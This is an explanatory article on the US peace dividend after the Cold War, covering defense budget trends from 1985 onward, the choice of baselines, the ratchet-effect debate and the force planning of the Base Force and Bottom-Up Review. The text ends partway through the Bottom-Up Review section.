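# The Post-Cold War Peace Dividend and the 1990s Defense Drawdown

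## How the Cold War build-up ended and what a peace dividend is

A peace dividend is the money, labor and industrial capacity that become free for other uses when military spending falls after a threat recedes. The phrase is mostly associated with the end of the Cold War, the armed rivalry between the United States, the Soviet Union and their allies that ran from the late 1940s to 1991. Between the mid-1980s and the late 1990s, governments on both sides cut the forces, weapons programs, bases and agencies they had built for that rivalry. Americans called the planned reduction the drawdown, or sometimes the "build-down".

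### The establishment at its peak

American military spending rose in three waves during the Cold War, for the wars in Korea and Vietnam and then in the 1980s under President Ronald Reagan. Measured by budget authority, the legal permission to commit money, the Reagan build-up peaked in fiscal year 1985 (October 1984 to September 1985). From the figures in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Budget for FY2001*, that peak works out at about $450 billion in 2001 dollars, or about one and a half times the fiscal 2000 budget. Lowenstein and Peach, in *The Impact of the Current Defense Build-down*, put defense at 6.3 percent of gross domestic product in 1987.

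In 1990, before most of the cuts in personnel, more than 6 million Americans depended directly on the Department of Defense for their living. About half of them worked for defense companies, almost a million were civilian employees of the Pentagon, and 2.1 million served in the armed forces. The aerospace industry sold about $97 billion of goods and services in 1985, including $50.5 billion of aircraft, $18.6 billion of space systems and $11.4 billion of missiles, according to the Aerospace Industries Association's *Aerospace Facts and Figures 1986-1987*. That was 4.1 percent of all American manufacturers' sales. The total includes airliners, so it overstates how much of the industry's business came from the Pentagon, but it gives an idea of the size of the industry that stood to lose from defense cuts.

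### From Gorbachev to the Soviet dissolution

The usual story is that the Soviet Union collapsed and the United States then cut its military. The dates do not fit.

| Year | Soviet Union and Europe | American defense spending |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1985 | March: Mikhail Gorbachev becomes Soviet leader | Budget authority peaks. December: the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings law sets deficit targets, with automatic cuts if Congress misses them |
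| 1986 | Gorbachev begins domestic reforms | Congress cuts defense in real terms, and the first automatic cuts take effect |
| 1987 | December: the two powers sign a treaty banning intermediate-range missiles | Real cuts in budget authority continue |
| 1988 | December: Gorbachev announces troop withdrawals from eastern Europe | Real cuts continue |
| 1989 | February: the last Soviet troops leave Afghanistan. June: Poland holds partly free elections. November 9: the Berlin Wall opens | November: the Pentagon tells the services to find $180 billion in reductions |
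| 1990 | October: Germany reunites | January: President George H. W. Bush requests real cuts of 2 percent a year. August: Bush announces a 25 percent cut in forces. October: Congress and the White House agree on spending caps |
| 1991 | July: the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet alliance, dissolves. August: a coup against Gorbachev fails. December: the Soviet Union dissolves | January: the administration presents its smaller "base force" |

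Snider (1993), in *Strategy, Forces and Budgets*, a study for the Army War College, drew partly on interviews with the people involved to trace how the Bush administration planned its defense reductions. Snider found that Congress drove the decline in real defense spending that began in fiscal 1986, under Reagan. By 1989, before the Berlin Wall fell, Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, counted an 11 percent real decline over four years.

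General Colin Powell, who succeeded Crowe that October, had already told Army colleagues why the build-up had ended. He said that the public had seen procurement scandals, trade problems and a growing national debt, and no longer supported the military at any cost. Powell said all this "happened before Gorbachev". That is slightly inaccurate, since Gorbachev took office seven months before fiscal 1986 began, but the Soviet withdrawals were still years away, and debt explains the timing better. The Department of Defense's *National Defense Budget Estimates FY 1987* (1986) already had to include two versions of its summary tables, one from before the automatic cuts and one from after.

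So the end of the rivalry does not explain the whole fall from 1985, but it did change what officials were willing to plan for. In February 1989 the service chiefs asked for 2 percent real growth a year, and Bush settled on a path that started flat and then rose slowly. Eleven months later, after the Berlin Wall had opened, he sent Congress a plan for five years of decline, the first such request from an administration since 1974.

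### Who wanted the dividend, and for what

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Peace to End All Wars* (1990) complained that by then politicians and pundits were already spending the money. In Snider's account, Democrats wanted it for domestic programs, Republicans wanted to reduce the deficit, and members of both parties wanted tax relief.

They also disagreed about the size of the peace dividend. William Kaufmann of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, proposed halving defense spending over ten years, to $160.1 billion in 1990 dollars. His plan assumed at least three months' warning before any large war. Liberal Democrats in the House, such as Barney Frank, wanted to move large sums to domestic programs immediately, while more conservative colleagues would cut only $10 billion to $12 billion from the president's request for fiscal 1991. At the House Budget Committee's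 request, the Congressional Budget Office estimated how cuts would affect the economy in *Summary of the Economic Effects of Reduced Defense Spending* (1990), which was ready in time for that spring's debate.

The deficit then came to dominate the debate. A slowing economy and the rescue of failed savings and loan institutions raised the expected deficit $131 billion above the administration's estimate. Under the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings law, a deficit that large threatened to trigger automatic cuts of 25 percent in defense and 38 percent in domestic programs, which neither party could accept. The settlement of October 1990 put separate ceilings on defense, domestic and international spending, and for three years it barred Congress from moving money between them. During those years, Congress could use savings from further defense cuts to reduce the deficit but not to pay for domestic programs.

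The demand for a dividend outlasted the agreement because the deficit, which the Congressional Budget Office projected at $362 billion for 1992, left Congress little room to spend more on health care, education, research or public works. If Congress approved the administration's defense plan and kept to the overall limits, other programs would have to shrink in real terms in 1994 and 1995. Cutting defense was the obvious way to pay for more domestic spending without a tax increase.

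The recession of 1990 and 1991 strengthened calls for the dividend, according to *The peace dividend and defense conversion in the United States*, a doctoral study of the period. The recession also made members of Congress more protective of the jobs that particular cuts would destroy, and Snider lists unemployment among the reasons the agreed defense ceilings held.

Economists disagreed about whether the country would end up richer. Ireland and Otrok (1992), in *Forecasting the Effects of Reduced Defense Spending*, used a statistical model that projects forward from past relationships between economic variables. It implied that the cuts Bush had proposed in 1991 would lower national output in both the short and the long run, even if the government used the savings to pay down debt. The Budget Office's larger models produced markedly different long-run results. The disagreement is a reason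 to distinguish the resources that a cut releases from the benefits of using them. Engineers without contracts, for example, are a released resource, but the country gains only once someone employs them on something else.

### How to read a defense budget

Much of the disagreement over the size of the dividend arose because people counted different things. In an invented example, a small country's navy spends $60 million a year on pay and orders one $40 million ship every year, paying for each ship in four equal yearly installments. In year 1, the legislature decides that each new ship will cost $20 million from then on. An older plan had promised the navy $5 million more every year.

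| Year | Budget authority ($ million) | Outlays ($ million) | Earlier plan ($ million) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 80 | 95 | 105 |
| 2 | 80 | 90 | 110 |
| 3 | 80 | 85 | 115 |
| 4 | 80 | 80 | 120 |

Budget authority, the permission to commit money, drops at once, but outlays, the money paid out, take four years to follow because the navy is still paying for big ships it ordered earlier. Actual U.S. spending followed the same pattern. Authority peaked in fiscal 1985, but Lowenstein and Peach measured the fall in real outlays from 1987 and found it had reached only 11 percent by fiscal 1992. The ceilings for fiscal 1991 allowed $297.7 billion in defense outlays and $288.9 billion in new authority.

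Over four years, the invented legislature saved $80 million in authority but only $50 million in outlays, measured from the year 0 level. Measured from the earlier plan, it saved $130 million in authority. A baseline is the path against which a cut is measured, and the choice of baseline can make the same decision look modest or severe.

Officials and analysts in Washington measured defense cuts against planned budgets rather than current ones. When Defense Secretary Richard Cheney's department ordered $180 billion in reductions, Lawrence Korb of Brookings objected that the sum covered three years and came off planned budgets. The Heritage Foundation's *The Defense Budget Debate* likewise promised taxpayers a dividend of $131 billion over five years, measured against the administration's 1990 proposal. Official budget projections encouraged this practice. In the early 1980s, the Congressional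 Budget Office generally projected that programs with annual appropriations would only keep pace with inflation, but for defense it used the levels in the previous year's congressional budget plan.

Inflation can also distort comparisons between years. If prices in the invented country rise 5 percent a year, the $80 million of year 4 buys only what $66 million bought in year 0. Constant dollars correct for this by restating every sum in the prices of one base year, which has to be named. Without this correction, even the word "flat" is ambiguous. When Bush's advisers proposed a flat defense budget in 1989, some took it to mean spending that kept up with inflation, while others took it to mean a fixed dollar amount, which would have been a cut every year after inflation.

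### The ratchet effect

Even given these cuts, a sceptic could doubt that a state ever gives back what it gained in an emergency. Robert Higgs, an economic historian, made the best-known case for that doubt in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). His earlier article, *Crisis, bigger government, and ideological change* (1985), had already set out the model, which divides a crisis into five stages: normal growth, rapid expansion, maturity, retrenchment and a new normality.

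The ratchet effect is measured against the size government would have reached without the crisis. If government has size $S$ when the crisis begins and has been growing at a steady rate $g$, that size after $t$ years is $Se^{gt}$. Higgs accepts that a real retrenchment follows the crisis. In a ratchet, the retrenchment stops before government returns to this path, and government then stays above it indefinitely. If government eventually returns to the path, the expansion was temporary and there was no ratchet.

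Higgs gives two reasons why government only partly retreats after an emergency. Agencies acquire staff and clients who defend them. More important, in his view, people who have lived under emergency powers get used to them, find that the worst predictions did not come true, and stop objecting.

Tyler Cowen, another economist, answered that most of the growth in government would have happened without war. Econlib (2014) quotes his example of Sweden, which stayed out of both world wars and still built one of the largest governments in the developed world. The figures in Higgs's own encyclopedia article for Econlib support this. Between 1913 and 1996, public spending rose from 10.4 to 64.1 percent of national output in Sweden and from 7.5 to 32.4 percent in the United States. This is a good objection to the claim that crises are the main cause of government growth. It is a much weaker objection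 to the narrower claim that what governments build during a crisis tends to outlast it, and this is the claim that evidence from the 1990s can test.

Higgs distinguishes the size of government from its scope (how many matters it tries to control) and its power to coerce. In the Independent Institute's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, he complains that economists keep testing the theory on spending alone, when the legacies that matter most are institutional and ideological. The complaint is fair, but a theory is hard to refute if its defenders can shift from budgets to laws and from laws to attitudes. It is better to decide in advance what would count as evidence in four categories: size, legal powers, mission and the ability to rebuild.

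Size means budgets, staff and facilities. If these settle well above their levels before the build-up, that supports Higgs, but a return to those levels or lower that lasts for years does not. The result depends on the starting point, because the Reagan build-up came during a forty-year emergency, and a budget could fall back to its late-1970s level and still be far larger than in 1948. The result also depends on the unit of measurement. Lowenstein and Peach expected Bush's plan to bring defense down to 3.6 percent of national output by 1997, the lowest share since the Second World War, while the doctoral study of the dividend found that the budget's low point in the 1990s only equaled the Cold War average.

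Evidence from legal powers is easier to interpret, because Congress either repealed a Cold War statute, let it lapse, or left it in force. A power that remains after the threat behind it has ended is evidence for the ratchet, even if the agency holding it has lost half its staff.

Changes in an agency's mission are harder to judge. If an agency closes once its enemy is gone, that is evidence against Higgs, while keeping its staff and finding them a new purpose supports him. But a new purpose can also be a response to a real danger, since Iraq invaded Kuwait on the day Bush announced the 25 percent cut. Evidence that leaders decided to keep an organization before looking for a reason would point to a ratchet.

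Cheney often quoted a 1948 complaint by James Forrestal, the first secretary of defense, that the country had scrapped its war machine out of good will rather than good sense. Paul Wolfowitz, Cheney's policy chief, wanted a hedge against a Soviet reversal, so the new strategy included "reconstitution", the capacity to raise new units around small cadres and restart arms production on a large scale. Keeping that capacity preserves part of the old establishment and gives the next expansion a head start, as Higgs would predict, but cautious officials may also be more willing to cut the rest because they have it. Where a government kept the means to rebuild, the evidence to look for is what they cost and whether the standing forces shrank further because of them. Where a government lost those means unintentionally, the ratchet effect did not fully hold.

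## The American defense budget from 1985 to 2001

The size of the budget is the easiest part of the ratchet effect to test, because the Pentagon reissues its budget history every year in constant dollars. The table below draws on the Department of Defense's *National Defense Budget Estimates for FY 2024* (2023). The dollar columns give the Pentagon's budget authority in billions of 2024 dollars, including war funding. "Operations" covers training, fuel, repairs, running bases and most civilian salaries. The last column covers outlays on all national defense, which also includes the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons work.

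| Fiscal year | Total | Procurement | Operations | National defense, % of GDP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1985 | 775 | 230 | 220 | 5.9 |
| 1986 | 746 | 213 | 211 | 6.0 |
| 1987 | 722 | 178 | 216 | 5.9 |
| 1988 | 708 | 171 | 214 | 5.7 |
| 1989 | 699 | 164 | 216 | 5.5 |
| 1990 | 685 | 163 | 214 | 5.1 |
| 1991 | 623 | 140 | 257 | 4.5 |
| 1992 | 619 | 120 | 206 | 4.6 |
| 1993 | 584 | 99 | 205 | 4.3 |
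| 1994 | 538 | 81 | 198 | 3.9 |
| 1995 | 535 | 79 | 204 | 3.6 |
| 1996 | 521 | 76 | 199 | 3.3 |
| 1997 | 515 | 76 | 192 | 3.2 |
| 1998 | 502 | 78 | 195 | 3.0 |
| 1999 | 527 | 88 | 205 | 2.9 |
| 2000 | 536 | 93 | 209 | 2.9 |
| 2001 | 571 | 104 | 230 | 2.9 |

The budget fell by 35 percent between fiscal 1985 and fiscal 1998, with more than half of the fall in the four years after fiscal 1990. The Gulf War caused the jump in operations funding in 1991. The war hardly affects the total for fiscal 1991 and 1992 combined, because allied governments contributed $48 billion in cash, which the Pentagon subtracts from the total. Most of that money was subtracted in fiscal 1991, however, so that year's fall looks steeper than the cut in the regular budget.

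Outlays fell later than budget authority. By 1989, four years of cuts in authority had produced no dividend in the Treasury's payments. In the Congressional Research Service tables, outlays stay at $412 billion to $413 billion in 2001 dollars from fiscal 1986 to fiscal 1989, then drop by about 30 percent by 1998.

From fiscal 1996 to fiscal 1999, the defense budget in dollars was slightly below its fiscal 1980 level, so the drawdown reversed the entire Reagan build-up for at least four years. It did not reverse all of the growth in spending since the start of the Cold War. Even at its low point in 1998, the budget was 2.5 percent above the post-Vietnam low and about twice the budget of fiscal 1950, on the eve of the Korean War.

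Higgs's model assumes that government would have grown anyway, so share of GDP is the fairer comparison, and it provides much weaker evidence for a ratchet. Defense spending was 2.9 percent of GDP in fiscal 1999, below the 3.9 percent of 1948 but well above the roughly 1 percent of the 1930s.

### The October 1990 summit

Until 1990, defense cuts depended on each year's argument between the president and Congress. That October, the White House and congressional leaders held a budget summit that put the cuts into law. The resulting Budget Enforcement Act capped the budget authority that Congress could grant through annual appropriations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *President's FY2027 Budget Request in Historical Context*. If Congress exceeded a cap, automatic cuts would cancel the excess. The act also applied a pay-as-you-go rule to mandatory spending, which covers programs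 such as Social Security that pay out under permanent law.

Together these rules largely determined how Congress could use savings from defense. Through fiscal 1993, the separate ceilings kept Congress from spending them on domestic appropriations. The pay-as-you-go rule required Congress to offset tax cuts and new benefits with tax increases or cuts to other benefits, and defense savings did not count as an offset. In fiscal 1993, for example, the Pentagon received $11 billion less than the administration's February 1991 plan had allotted, and the rules allowed Congress to use the difference only to reduce the deficit.

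For fiscal 1994 and 1995, the agreement set a single limit on all annual appropriations without fixing the mix of military and domestic spending, as the Heritage Foundation noted at the time. Congress could then have moved money between the two. But it again barred such transfers in its 1995 budget resolution, and that August the Senate voted 63 to 37 against Senator Dale Bumpers's attempt to lift the ban.

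The summit also deepened the cuts. According to *Balancing Strategy, Forces, and Resources*, a RAND Corporation research summary (Larson, Orletsky and Leuschner, 2001), the planners of the base force had paired a 25 percent cut in active forces with a cut of only 10 percent in long-term budget authority. The summit required a 25 percent cut in budget authority as well. The Pentagon made up much of the difference by cutting long-term modernization, the weapons it had planned to develop and buy later in the decade.

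### Procurement fell and operations held

Procurement made up 30 percent of the Pentagon's budget in fiscal 1985 but accounted for more than half of the budget's decline between then and 1998. By fiscal 1997, procurement spending had fallen by two-thirds and operations spending by 13 percent. The Pentagon spent slightly more on procurement than on operations in 1985, but two and a half times as much on operations as on procurement in 1997.

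According to Congressional Research Service figures, funding for military pay fell by 32 percent from 1985 to 2000, and funding for research fell by 15 percent. Funding for defense work at the Department of Energy, most of it nuclear, grew by 12 percent.

Weapons orders are easy to postpone, especially after a build-up has filled the inventory with new equipment, but postponing them doesn't remove the cost. Gerlach (1992), an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, cited a Congressional Budget Office estimate that keeping the base force equipped would cost $20 billion to $65 billion more per year by the mid-2000s than in 1997, in 1992 dollars. The cost would rise because much of the saving planned for 1993 to 1997 came from putting off replacements.

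Operations spending was harder to cut. Between fiscal 1985 and 1998 it fell by only 12 percent while the number of active-duty troops fell by 35 percent, so operations spending per service member rose by about a third. Larson and colleagues give two reasons: the Pentagon cut forces faster than it cut bases and other infrastructure, and from 1993 to 1998 it sent troops on peace operations that were more frequent, larger and longer than planners had expected.

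The Pentagon covered overruns in operating costs with money planned for procurement. RAND's researchers describe funds that "migrated" from investment to operations and support year after year. Procurement was easier to postpone because a squadron can usually fly old aircraft for another year but can't fly without fuel. Each year the Pentagon planned for procurement to recover a few years later, and each year's operating bills delayed the recovery. The defense review of 1997 set a goal of $60 billion a year for procurement by 2001, up from $43 billion at the time. Procurement reached $62.6 billion in fiscal 2001, but only after Congress had raised the whole defense budget.

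### Why estimates run from $131 billion to $2 trillion

Fiscal 1994 is a useful example because the regular budget, excluding Gulf War costs and allied payments, fell faster that year than in any other year of the drawdown. The Pentagon received $251 billion in budget authority. The table compares actual spending with six baselines, all calculated from Congressional Research Service data, in billions of 1994 dollars. The rows for the 1985 share of GDP and the 1980 budget cover all national defense, and the GDP row counts outlays.

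| Baseline for fiscal 1994 | Baseline amount | Actual | Dividend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1985 share of GDP (6.1 percent) | 424 | 282 | 142 |
| 1985 budget plus inflation | 375 | 251 | 124 |
| Bush's first plan, early 1989 | 350 | 251 | 99 |
| Bush's plan of January 1990 | 308 | 251 | 57 |
| Bush's plan of February 1991 | 278 | 251 | 27 |
| 1980 budget plus inflation | 257 | 263 | −6 |

The peace dividend calculated from a single year's budget can therefore range from zero to $142 billion. Published totals also cover different numbers of years.

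The Heritage Foundation's figure of $131 billion is the five-year difference between the budget plans of January 1990 and February 1991. Comparing the plans for fiscal 1991 to 1995 gives a similar figure, $124 billion. These were planned reductions, most of which had not yet been made. The actual reduction was larger, with budgets for those years totaling $187 billion less than the January 1990 plan.

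The $2 trillion figure comes from *The Peace Dividend*, a chart by Mehuron (1999) in *Air Force Magazine*. Mehuron held the Pentagon's 1985 budget constant after inflation for twenty years, which gave $8.5 trillion in 2000 dollars, and subtracted the $6.4 trillion in actual and planned budgets for 1985 to 2004. In the yearly figures behind the chart, about $134 billion of the difference arose by fiscal 1989, before the Berlin Wall opened. Another $747 billion came from projected budgets for fiscal 2000 to 2004, and some of that never materialized. By fiscal 2004, new wars had brought the Pentagon's budget back to within 1 percent of its 1985 level. The same method gives about $1.4 trillion for the years that had ended when the chart appeared.

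Gerlach thought 1985 was a misleading baseline because it was the peak of an unusual build-up, so measuring from it makes a return to ordinary Cold War budgets look like drastic cuts. By his account, real defense spending in 1992 was about the same as in the early 1960s, when the Soviet Union was at full strength. This is a fair objection to the $2 trillion figure, but it doesn't make 1980 the right baseline, since nobody in 1989 was proposing to return to 1980 spending levels.

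Measuring the drawdown by defense spending's share of GDP overstates the cuts, because that share falls whenever the economy grows faster than defense spending, even if nothing is cut. If real defense outlays had stayed at their 1986 level, economic growth alone would have reduced them from 6.2 percent of GDP to about 4.3 percent by 1999. The actual figure was 3.0 percent, so growth accounts for more than half of the fall.

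Earlier budget plans give the closest estimate of what the country would have spent had the Cold War rivalry continued. Bush's first plan is the best candidate, because his administration drew it up months before the Berlin Wall opened. Actual budgets for fiscal 1990 to 1994 totaled $246 billion less than that plan. This figure probably overstates the savings from the end of the Cold War, because Congress had been rejecting such plans for years. In February 1986 the Reagan administration projected $396 billion for fiscal 1991, and the Pentagon got $276 billion. Measured against later plans, the dividend can also be negative. Budgets for fiscal 1995 to 1999 totaled $70 billion more than the Clinton administration had planned in February 1994.

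### Where the money went

In 1995 Mike Moore, the editor of *The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, ran an article asking where the peace dividend was. Other writers complained that Congress was protecting the Pentagon while squeezing welfare, health care and education. *Percentages of Reality* (1995), an editorial in Air & Space Forces Magazine, which is published by a pro-military association, answered that the Pentagon's budget was about 40 percent below its Cold War peak (nearer 35 percent in the official tables). It said that people who could not see the dividend were "not looking very hard", but conceded that increased spending on other programs had offset the effect of the cuts.

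The table below, based on Congressional Research Service figures, shows each type of federal outlay as a share of GDP and can be used to check who was right.

| Federal outlays, % of GDP | 1985 | 2000 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defense | 6.1 | 3.0 | −3.1 |
| Other annual appropriations | 3.9 | 3.4 | −0.5 |
| Mandatory programs | 9.7 | 9.9 | +0.2 |
| Net interest | 3.1 | 2.3 | −0.8 |
| Total | 22.9 | 18.7 | −4.2 |

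As a share of GDP, the defense savings did not go to domestic programs. Annual appropriations outside defense doubled from $163 billion to $326 billion but grew more slowly than GDP, and mandatory programs barely gained as a share of GDP. The offset that the editorial described exists only in dollars. Defense accounts for about three-quarters of the fall in total outlays as a share of GDP. Later data in a Congressional Research Service report (2006) show a slightly larger overall fall, with outlays at 18.4 percent of GDP in 2000.

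Federal revenue rose by about three percentage points of GDP between 1985 and 2000, so taxpayers did not get a tax cut either. With outlays down and revenue up as shares of GDP, the government went from large deficits to a surplus of $236 billion in fiscal 2000. If defense had still taken its 1985 share of GDP that year, it would have cost $293 billion more, eliminating the surplus.

This supports the view that the peace dividend came as lower borrowing. The link can't be traced directly, because a different Congress might have covered a larger defense budget with higher taxes or smaller benefits. But the 1990 budget rules were designed to favor deficit reduction, and the budget totals moved in that direction. Lower borrowing also helps explain why interest costs fell, though interest rates fell too.

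The complaint still has some force. A smaller national debt did not give people the clinics, schools or railways they wanted. Defense spending also remained close to its Cold War average after a large cut, even though there was no longer a Soviet Union to deter.

### Military cuts and growth across countries

Lower debt is a benefit only if the economy uses the freed resources well, and economists looked for evidence of that in other countries. Malcolm Knight, Norman Loayza and Delano Villanueva published the best-known study, *The Peace Dividend: Military Spending Cuts and Economic Growth*, in the International Monetary Fund's research journal in 1996. They added military spending to a standard model in which a country's output grows with its capital and labor, and fitted the model to data from many countries over time. They estimated that military spending slows growth by displacing productive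 investment and directing resources to less efficient uses. Their simulations implied that the cuts of the late 1980s would raise long-run output substantially.

Ireland and Otrok had forecast that defense cuts would reduce American output, whereas Knight and his coauthors found that cuts raise growth. Their methods differ enough to explain the disagreement. Ireland and Otrok relied only on American history, in which high military spending had often coincided with booms. Knight and his coauthors averaged over many countries, including poor ones where military spending may displace investment in factories. That average is a poor guide to the effects of cuts in a rich country that builds its own weapons. The American boom of the late 1990s can't show which view is right, because we don't know how the economy would have grown with a larger military.

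Hamid Davoodi and colleagues, writing in the same journal in 2001, studied public finances instead, with data for up to 130 countries. They found that when international and regional tensions eased, military spending fell and the nonmilitary share of government outlays rose. The United States fits this pattern, since the nonmilitary share of federal outlays rose from 73 to 84 percent between 1985 and 2000. But total outlays were shrinking relative to the economy, so a larger share of the budget for civilian programs did not mean that they took a larger share of national income.

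### The increases from fiscal 2000

By the fall of 1998 the heads of the armed services were reporting serious readiness problems, and the federal budget was moving into surplus. Larson and colleagues attribute the $112 billion added to the defense program, beginning in fiscal 2000, to these two pressures. Budget authority had already risen by about 5 percent after inflation in fiscal 1999. In February 1998 the administration planned to give the Pentagon $271 billion in fiscal 2001, but the final figure, with supplementary funding, was $319 billion.

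Nearly all of this increase came before the attacks of September 11, 2001, which occurred less than three weeks before the fiscal year ended, and no new superpower had appeared to prompt it. Deficits had pushed the defense budget down even before the Soviet Union withdrew from eastern Europe, and surpluses now made it easier to raise. The RAND researchers still judged the increase far too small to pay for the equipment purchases the Pentagon had been putting off.

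In fiscal 2006, the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq then pushed the budget past its 1985 peak. For fiscal 2026, Air & Space Forces Magazine (2026) lists $1,009 billion in budget authority for the Pentagon, or about $960 billion in 2024 dollars using the inflation forecast in the Pentagon's 2023 tables. That is roughly a quarter more than in 1985. Some of it is one-time money. According to the Department of Defense's *Background Briefing on FY 2026 Defense Budget*, the administration had sought $113 billion for the Pentagon that year through reconciliation, a procedure that lets a Senate majority pass budget measures without the other party's votes.

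For fiscal 2027 the president requested $1.5 trillion, which the Office of Management and Budget described as a 44 percent increase. Procurement alone would receive $413 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026). After inflation, that is about 70 percent more than procurement received at the 1985 peak and about five times its 1990s low. Congress looks unlikely to approve the full request. *Pentagon Lowers Its Sights on $1.5 Trillion Budget Request* (Rainey, 2026) reported in late October that officials were working on a plan closer to $1.1 trillion, while a stopgap law funded the government until December 11.

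The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends $1.07 trillion, which the committee calls the largest annual discretionary defense budget in American history in real terms. It would still be a smaller share of GDP than in 1985, at 3.22 percent compared with 5.9 percent.

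## The cut in American forces and the two-war standard

During the Cold War, American planners sized their conventional forces mainly against the Soviet army. When that army began to leave eastern Europe, the Pentagon needed another way to decide how many divisions, ships and aircraft to keep. It made three attempts between 1989 and 1997: the Base Force, the Bottom-Up Review of 1993 and the first Quadrennial Defense Review.

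The table shows the forces to be kept under the first two plans. Its figures come from Snider; Jaffe's *The Base Force* (2000), a set of excerpts from the official history; and *Report on the Bottom-Up Review* (1993) by Les Aspin, President Bill Clinton's first defense secretary. An Army division has roughly 15,000 soldiers and a fighter wing about 72 aircraft.

| | 1990 | Base Force, for 1995 | Bottom-Up Review, for 1999 |
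| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Army divisions, active | 18 | 12 | 10 |
| Army divisions, reserve | 10 | 6 | 5 or more |
| Fighter wings, active | 24 | 15 | 13 |
| Fighter wings, reserve | 12 | 11 | 7 |
| Aircraft carriers | 13 | 12 | 12 (one for reserves and training) |
| Navy ships | 545 | 451 | 346 |
| Heavy bombers | 268 | 181 | up to 184 |
| Marines, active | 197,000 | 170,600 | 174,000 |

Under these plans, the Army lost 44 percent of its active divisions, the Air Force lost 44 percent of its fighter wings, and the Navy lost one of its thirteen carriers. The 1997 review left the main units almost unchanged but cut personnel and weapons orders.

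### Powell's minimum

The Base Force began with a budget forecast. In the autumn of 1988, analysts on the Joint Staff, which works for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, sounded out budget officials in Congress and the White House. They concluded that defense would lose about 25 percent of its budget in real terms over five years, while the defense secretary's office expected it to lose 10 percent. The analysts drew up possible force cuts in the "Quiet Study", but Admiral Crowe, the chairman, shelved it in February 1989. He thought that offering smaller forces without a new strategy would invite deeper budget cuts.

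Powell, who replaced Crowe that October, asked to see the analysts' work because it matched his own thinking. On November 6, three days before the Berlin Wall opened, he gave them notes on the world he expected in 1994. The Warsaw Pact would be gone, Germany would be reunified, and the Soviet Union would have halved its forces. Powell named Korea and the Persian Gulf as the likely places for American involvement, nine months before Iraq invaded Kuwait. He wanted to cut the Army from 760,000 soldiers to 525,000 and the Navy from 551 ships to 400.

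Powell decided how large the military should be by asking what forces the United States needed to remain a superpower. He rejected a proposal from two senior commanders to base the strategy on what the commanders in each region needed. He also rejected planning against specific threats, because nobody could predict where the country would have to fight. His plan had four parts: nuclear forces, an Atlantic force, a Pacific force and a contingency force for sudden crises. Together they would have 1.6 million people on active duty, compared with 2.1 million at the time.

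In February 1990 Powell started calling this the Base Force, to make clear that it was a floor. He feared that without an agreed minimum, Congress would cut fast enough to ruin the all-volunteer military. That May he told *The Washington Post* that the country could safely cut 20 to 25 percent over four or five years, but going faster would "break" the armed forces.

### The service chiefs and Cheney's hedge

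The heads of the four services opposed the plan. Their own plans assumed that budgets would shrink by 2 percent a year, and they thought Powell was taking away their right to plan their forces. The Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986 had given the chairman of the Joint Chiefs more authority, which Powell used to stop the services from delaying the Joint Staff's work.

When Powell presented his numbers in February 1990, General Carl Vuono of the Army thought they were too low and needed rethinking. Admiral Carlisle Trost of the Navy offered no comment, even when asked what the capital ship of the next century would be. Trost had visited the Soviet Union the previous October and come away convinced that its navy was still modernizing. General Alfred Gray of the Marine Corps argued that geography, not the Soviet threat, determined how many Marines the country needed. He held out for 180,000, while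 Powell proposed 150,000. Powell raised his figure to 159,000 in August, and the plan that went to Congress allowed 170,600 for 1995.

Some of the chiefs cared more about the speed of the cuts than their size. According to Snider, the Air Force could have accepted a 40 percent cut in conventional forces if it had seven or eight years to make it. An internal Army study found that the Army could lose 35,000 soldiers a year without drastic harm to its readiness. Most of the chiefs came to support a 25 percent cut in the summer of 1990, once it was clear that Congress would not pay for the forces they wanted. They also had a tactical reason. One participant told Snider that if Cheney had offered 40 percent, Congress would have taken it and asked for more.

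Cheney and Wolfowitz objected instead that Powell was too optimistic about the Soviet Union. Wolfowitz's staff designed forces for three possible futures: peaceful economic competition, a troubled third world, and a turbulent Soviet Union that kept Europe unsettled. They then tested each force against the other futures. The resulting force was close to Powell's, but Wolfowitz wanted to reach it in 1997, while Powell by then wanted to reach it in 1994. A slower pace would let the government reverse the cuts if Moscow changed course.

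Jaffe reports that Cheney found Powell's forecast too optimistic and his case for the force levels too weak, and that he endorsed the Base Force only together with Wolfowitz's plans for rebuilding. This is fairly direct evidence that a hedge can make a cut easier to accept. But the hedge also meant that the country kept more troops for longer than Powell thought it needed.

The plan Cheney presented to Congress in June 1990 cut the budget by only 10 percent because he assumed no cuts in new weapons. Aspin, then chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, responded with a Congressional Budget Office study that estimated savings of 17 to 27 percent. That October's spending caps settled the argument in Aspin's favor.

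The Pentagon carried out the cuts in active forces but had much less success cutting the reserves. Powell wanted to reduce them from 1.56 million people to about 900,000, but Congress, where the reserves had powerful supporters, refused in 1992. Higgs's theory predicts that an organization's clients will defend it in this way.

### How "win-hold-win" became two wars

Clinton's team also began with the budget. On March 27, 1993, before the Bottom-Up Review had determined what forces the country needed, the administration published defense totals for the next five years. They were $104 billion below Bush's last projection, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Bottom-Down Review*. Senator Sam Nunn, the Democratic chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, complained that the numbers were "grabbed out of the air". The Heritage Foundation argued in *Why Aspins's 'Bottom-Up'. Defense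 Review Is a Charade* that the outcome was already settled.

Unlike Powell, Aspin's planners named enemies and studied two wars in detail: an attack by a rearmed Iraq on Kuwait and Saudi Arabia, and a North Korean invasion of South Korea. They assumed that a regional aggressor might have 400,000 to 750,000 troops, 2,000 to 4,000 tanks and 500 to 1,000 combat aircraft, and that it would attack with little warning while few American troops were nearby. American forces would halt the invasion, build up while wearing the enemy down, counterattack, and then leave a smaller force behind to keep the peace.

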